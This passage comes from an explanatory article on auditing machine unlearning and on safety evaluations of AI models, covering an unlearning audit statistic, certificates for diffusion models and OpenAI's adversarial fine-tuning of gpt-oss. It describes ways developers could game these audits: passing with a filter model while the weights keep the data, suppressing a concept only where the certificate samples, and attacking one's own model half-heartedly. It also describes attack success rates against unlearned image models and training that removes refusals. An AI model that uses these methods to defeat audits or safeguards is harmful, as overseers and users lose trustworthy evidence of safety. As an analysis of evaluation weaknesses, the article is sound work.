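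A developer could also train a model to score well. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, do this openly with a simpler statistic, which is meant to give people evidence that a provider has deleted their data:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)]

The provider passes the audit if G is clearly higher for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Tiwary and colleagues train the unlearned model until G reaches 6 on the forgotten answers, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. For three unlearning methods that had scored badly on the audit, this training raised the audit score by more than 0.30 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

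The unlearned model then works only as a filter. The original model drafts each reply, and the system rejects drafts with a high G and tries again without their main words. Users may never see the forgotten material, but the model that writes the replies still contains all of it. The audit result would therefore mean very little to someone worried about the weights leaking.

### What a certificate covers

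Some unlearning algorithms come with a proof that their models are hard to tell apart from retrained ones. The proof sets a limit, ε, such that no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one kind of model as with the other, apart from a small allowance. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an auditor that estimates a lower bound on ε by experiment. The bounds were very small for algorithms with proofs and often above 50 or 60 for those without. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, an ε that large guarantees nothing. Such an audit can disprove a claimed guarantee but can't prove one. It also requires the training algorithm, the starting weights and the program that shuffles the data, which few companies would hand over.

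Other certificates put an upper bound on how often a model will produce what it should have forgotten. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) developed one for image generators in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They first showed why counting successful attacks is unreliable. They attacked three models that had unlearned sexual content, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. No attack succeeded with 100 queries, but with 10,000 the average success rates for the three models were 8%, 60% and 65%, and still rising.

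Their certificate uses random sampling. The program takes the embedding of a prompt about the forbidden concept and moves it along a direction associated with that concept. One classifier checks that the new embedding still expresses the concept, and another checks whether the concept appears in the generated image. With 99% confidence,

leakage ≤ failed embeddings + images showing the concept + classifier errors + sampling margins

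For violent content in a model that had unlearned nothing, the bound was 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.271 + 0.040, or 73.7%. The first term counts every failed embedding as a leak, which is cautious but makes the bound loose.

Real attacks exceeded the certificate's limit on success rate in 4 of 36 comparisons, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Three of the four involved the unlearning method MACE. Mansi and colleagues attribute these cases to barely coherent prompts that their chosen direction had missed.

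A more basic reason is that the certificate limits the average probability of a leak across a range of embeddings, but an attacker looks for the worst one. If 1% of the embeddings always produced the forbidden image and the rest never did, the average would be 1%, but an attacker who found one of that 1% would succeed every time.

The sampling margins are probably too small as well. The theorem assumes independent samples, but the program made about 138,000 embeddings from 600 prompts, with 230 variations of each. If only the 600 prompts count as independent, the margin on failed embeddings grows from 0.5 points to about 7.6.

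A defender could meet this certificate by suppressing the concept within the sampled range and leaving it reachable outside it. The certificate also assumes that nobody changes the model's weights. The theorem in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* covers fine-tuning, but only within fixed limits.

### A test built for one model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI attacked it with malicious training designed for that one model. The test measured what the model could do after the attack, so it did not matter whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it during the attack.

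Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on a mix of public and internal questions. In early tests, the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking challenges.

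The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could use the browser. The hacking scores barely changed. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the multi-step exercises in simulated computer networks.

The release decision depended on whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" risk threshold, which the tests had not done, and whether the release would give people much that they couldn't already get. OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In tests run with the outside organisation SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The researchers had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Wallace and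 colleagues report that the results contributed to the release decision.

A developer can defeat this kind of test by attacking its own model half-heartedly. OpenAI used its best training methods but didn't try restoring the biology text it had filtered out, though Wallace and colleagues list this as a possible source of further gains. The omission may not have mattered much. OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without that filtering, did about as well on the biology tests, so the filtering apparently had little effect.

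The comparison with other open models has a weakness that no single test can fix. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.
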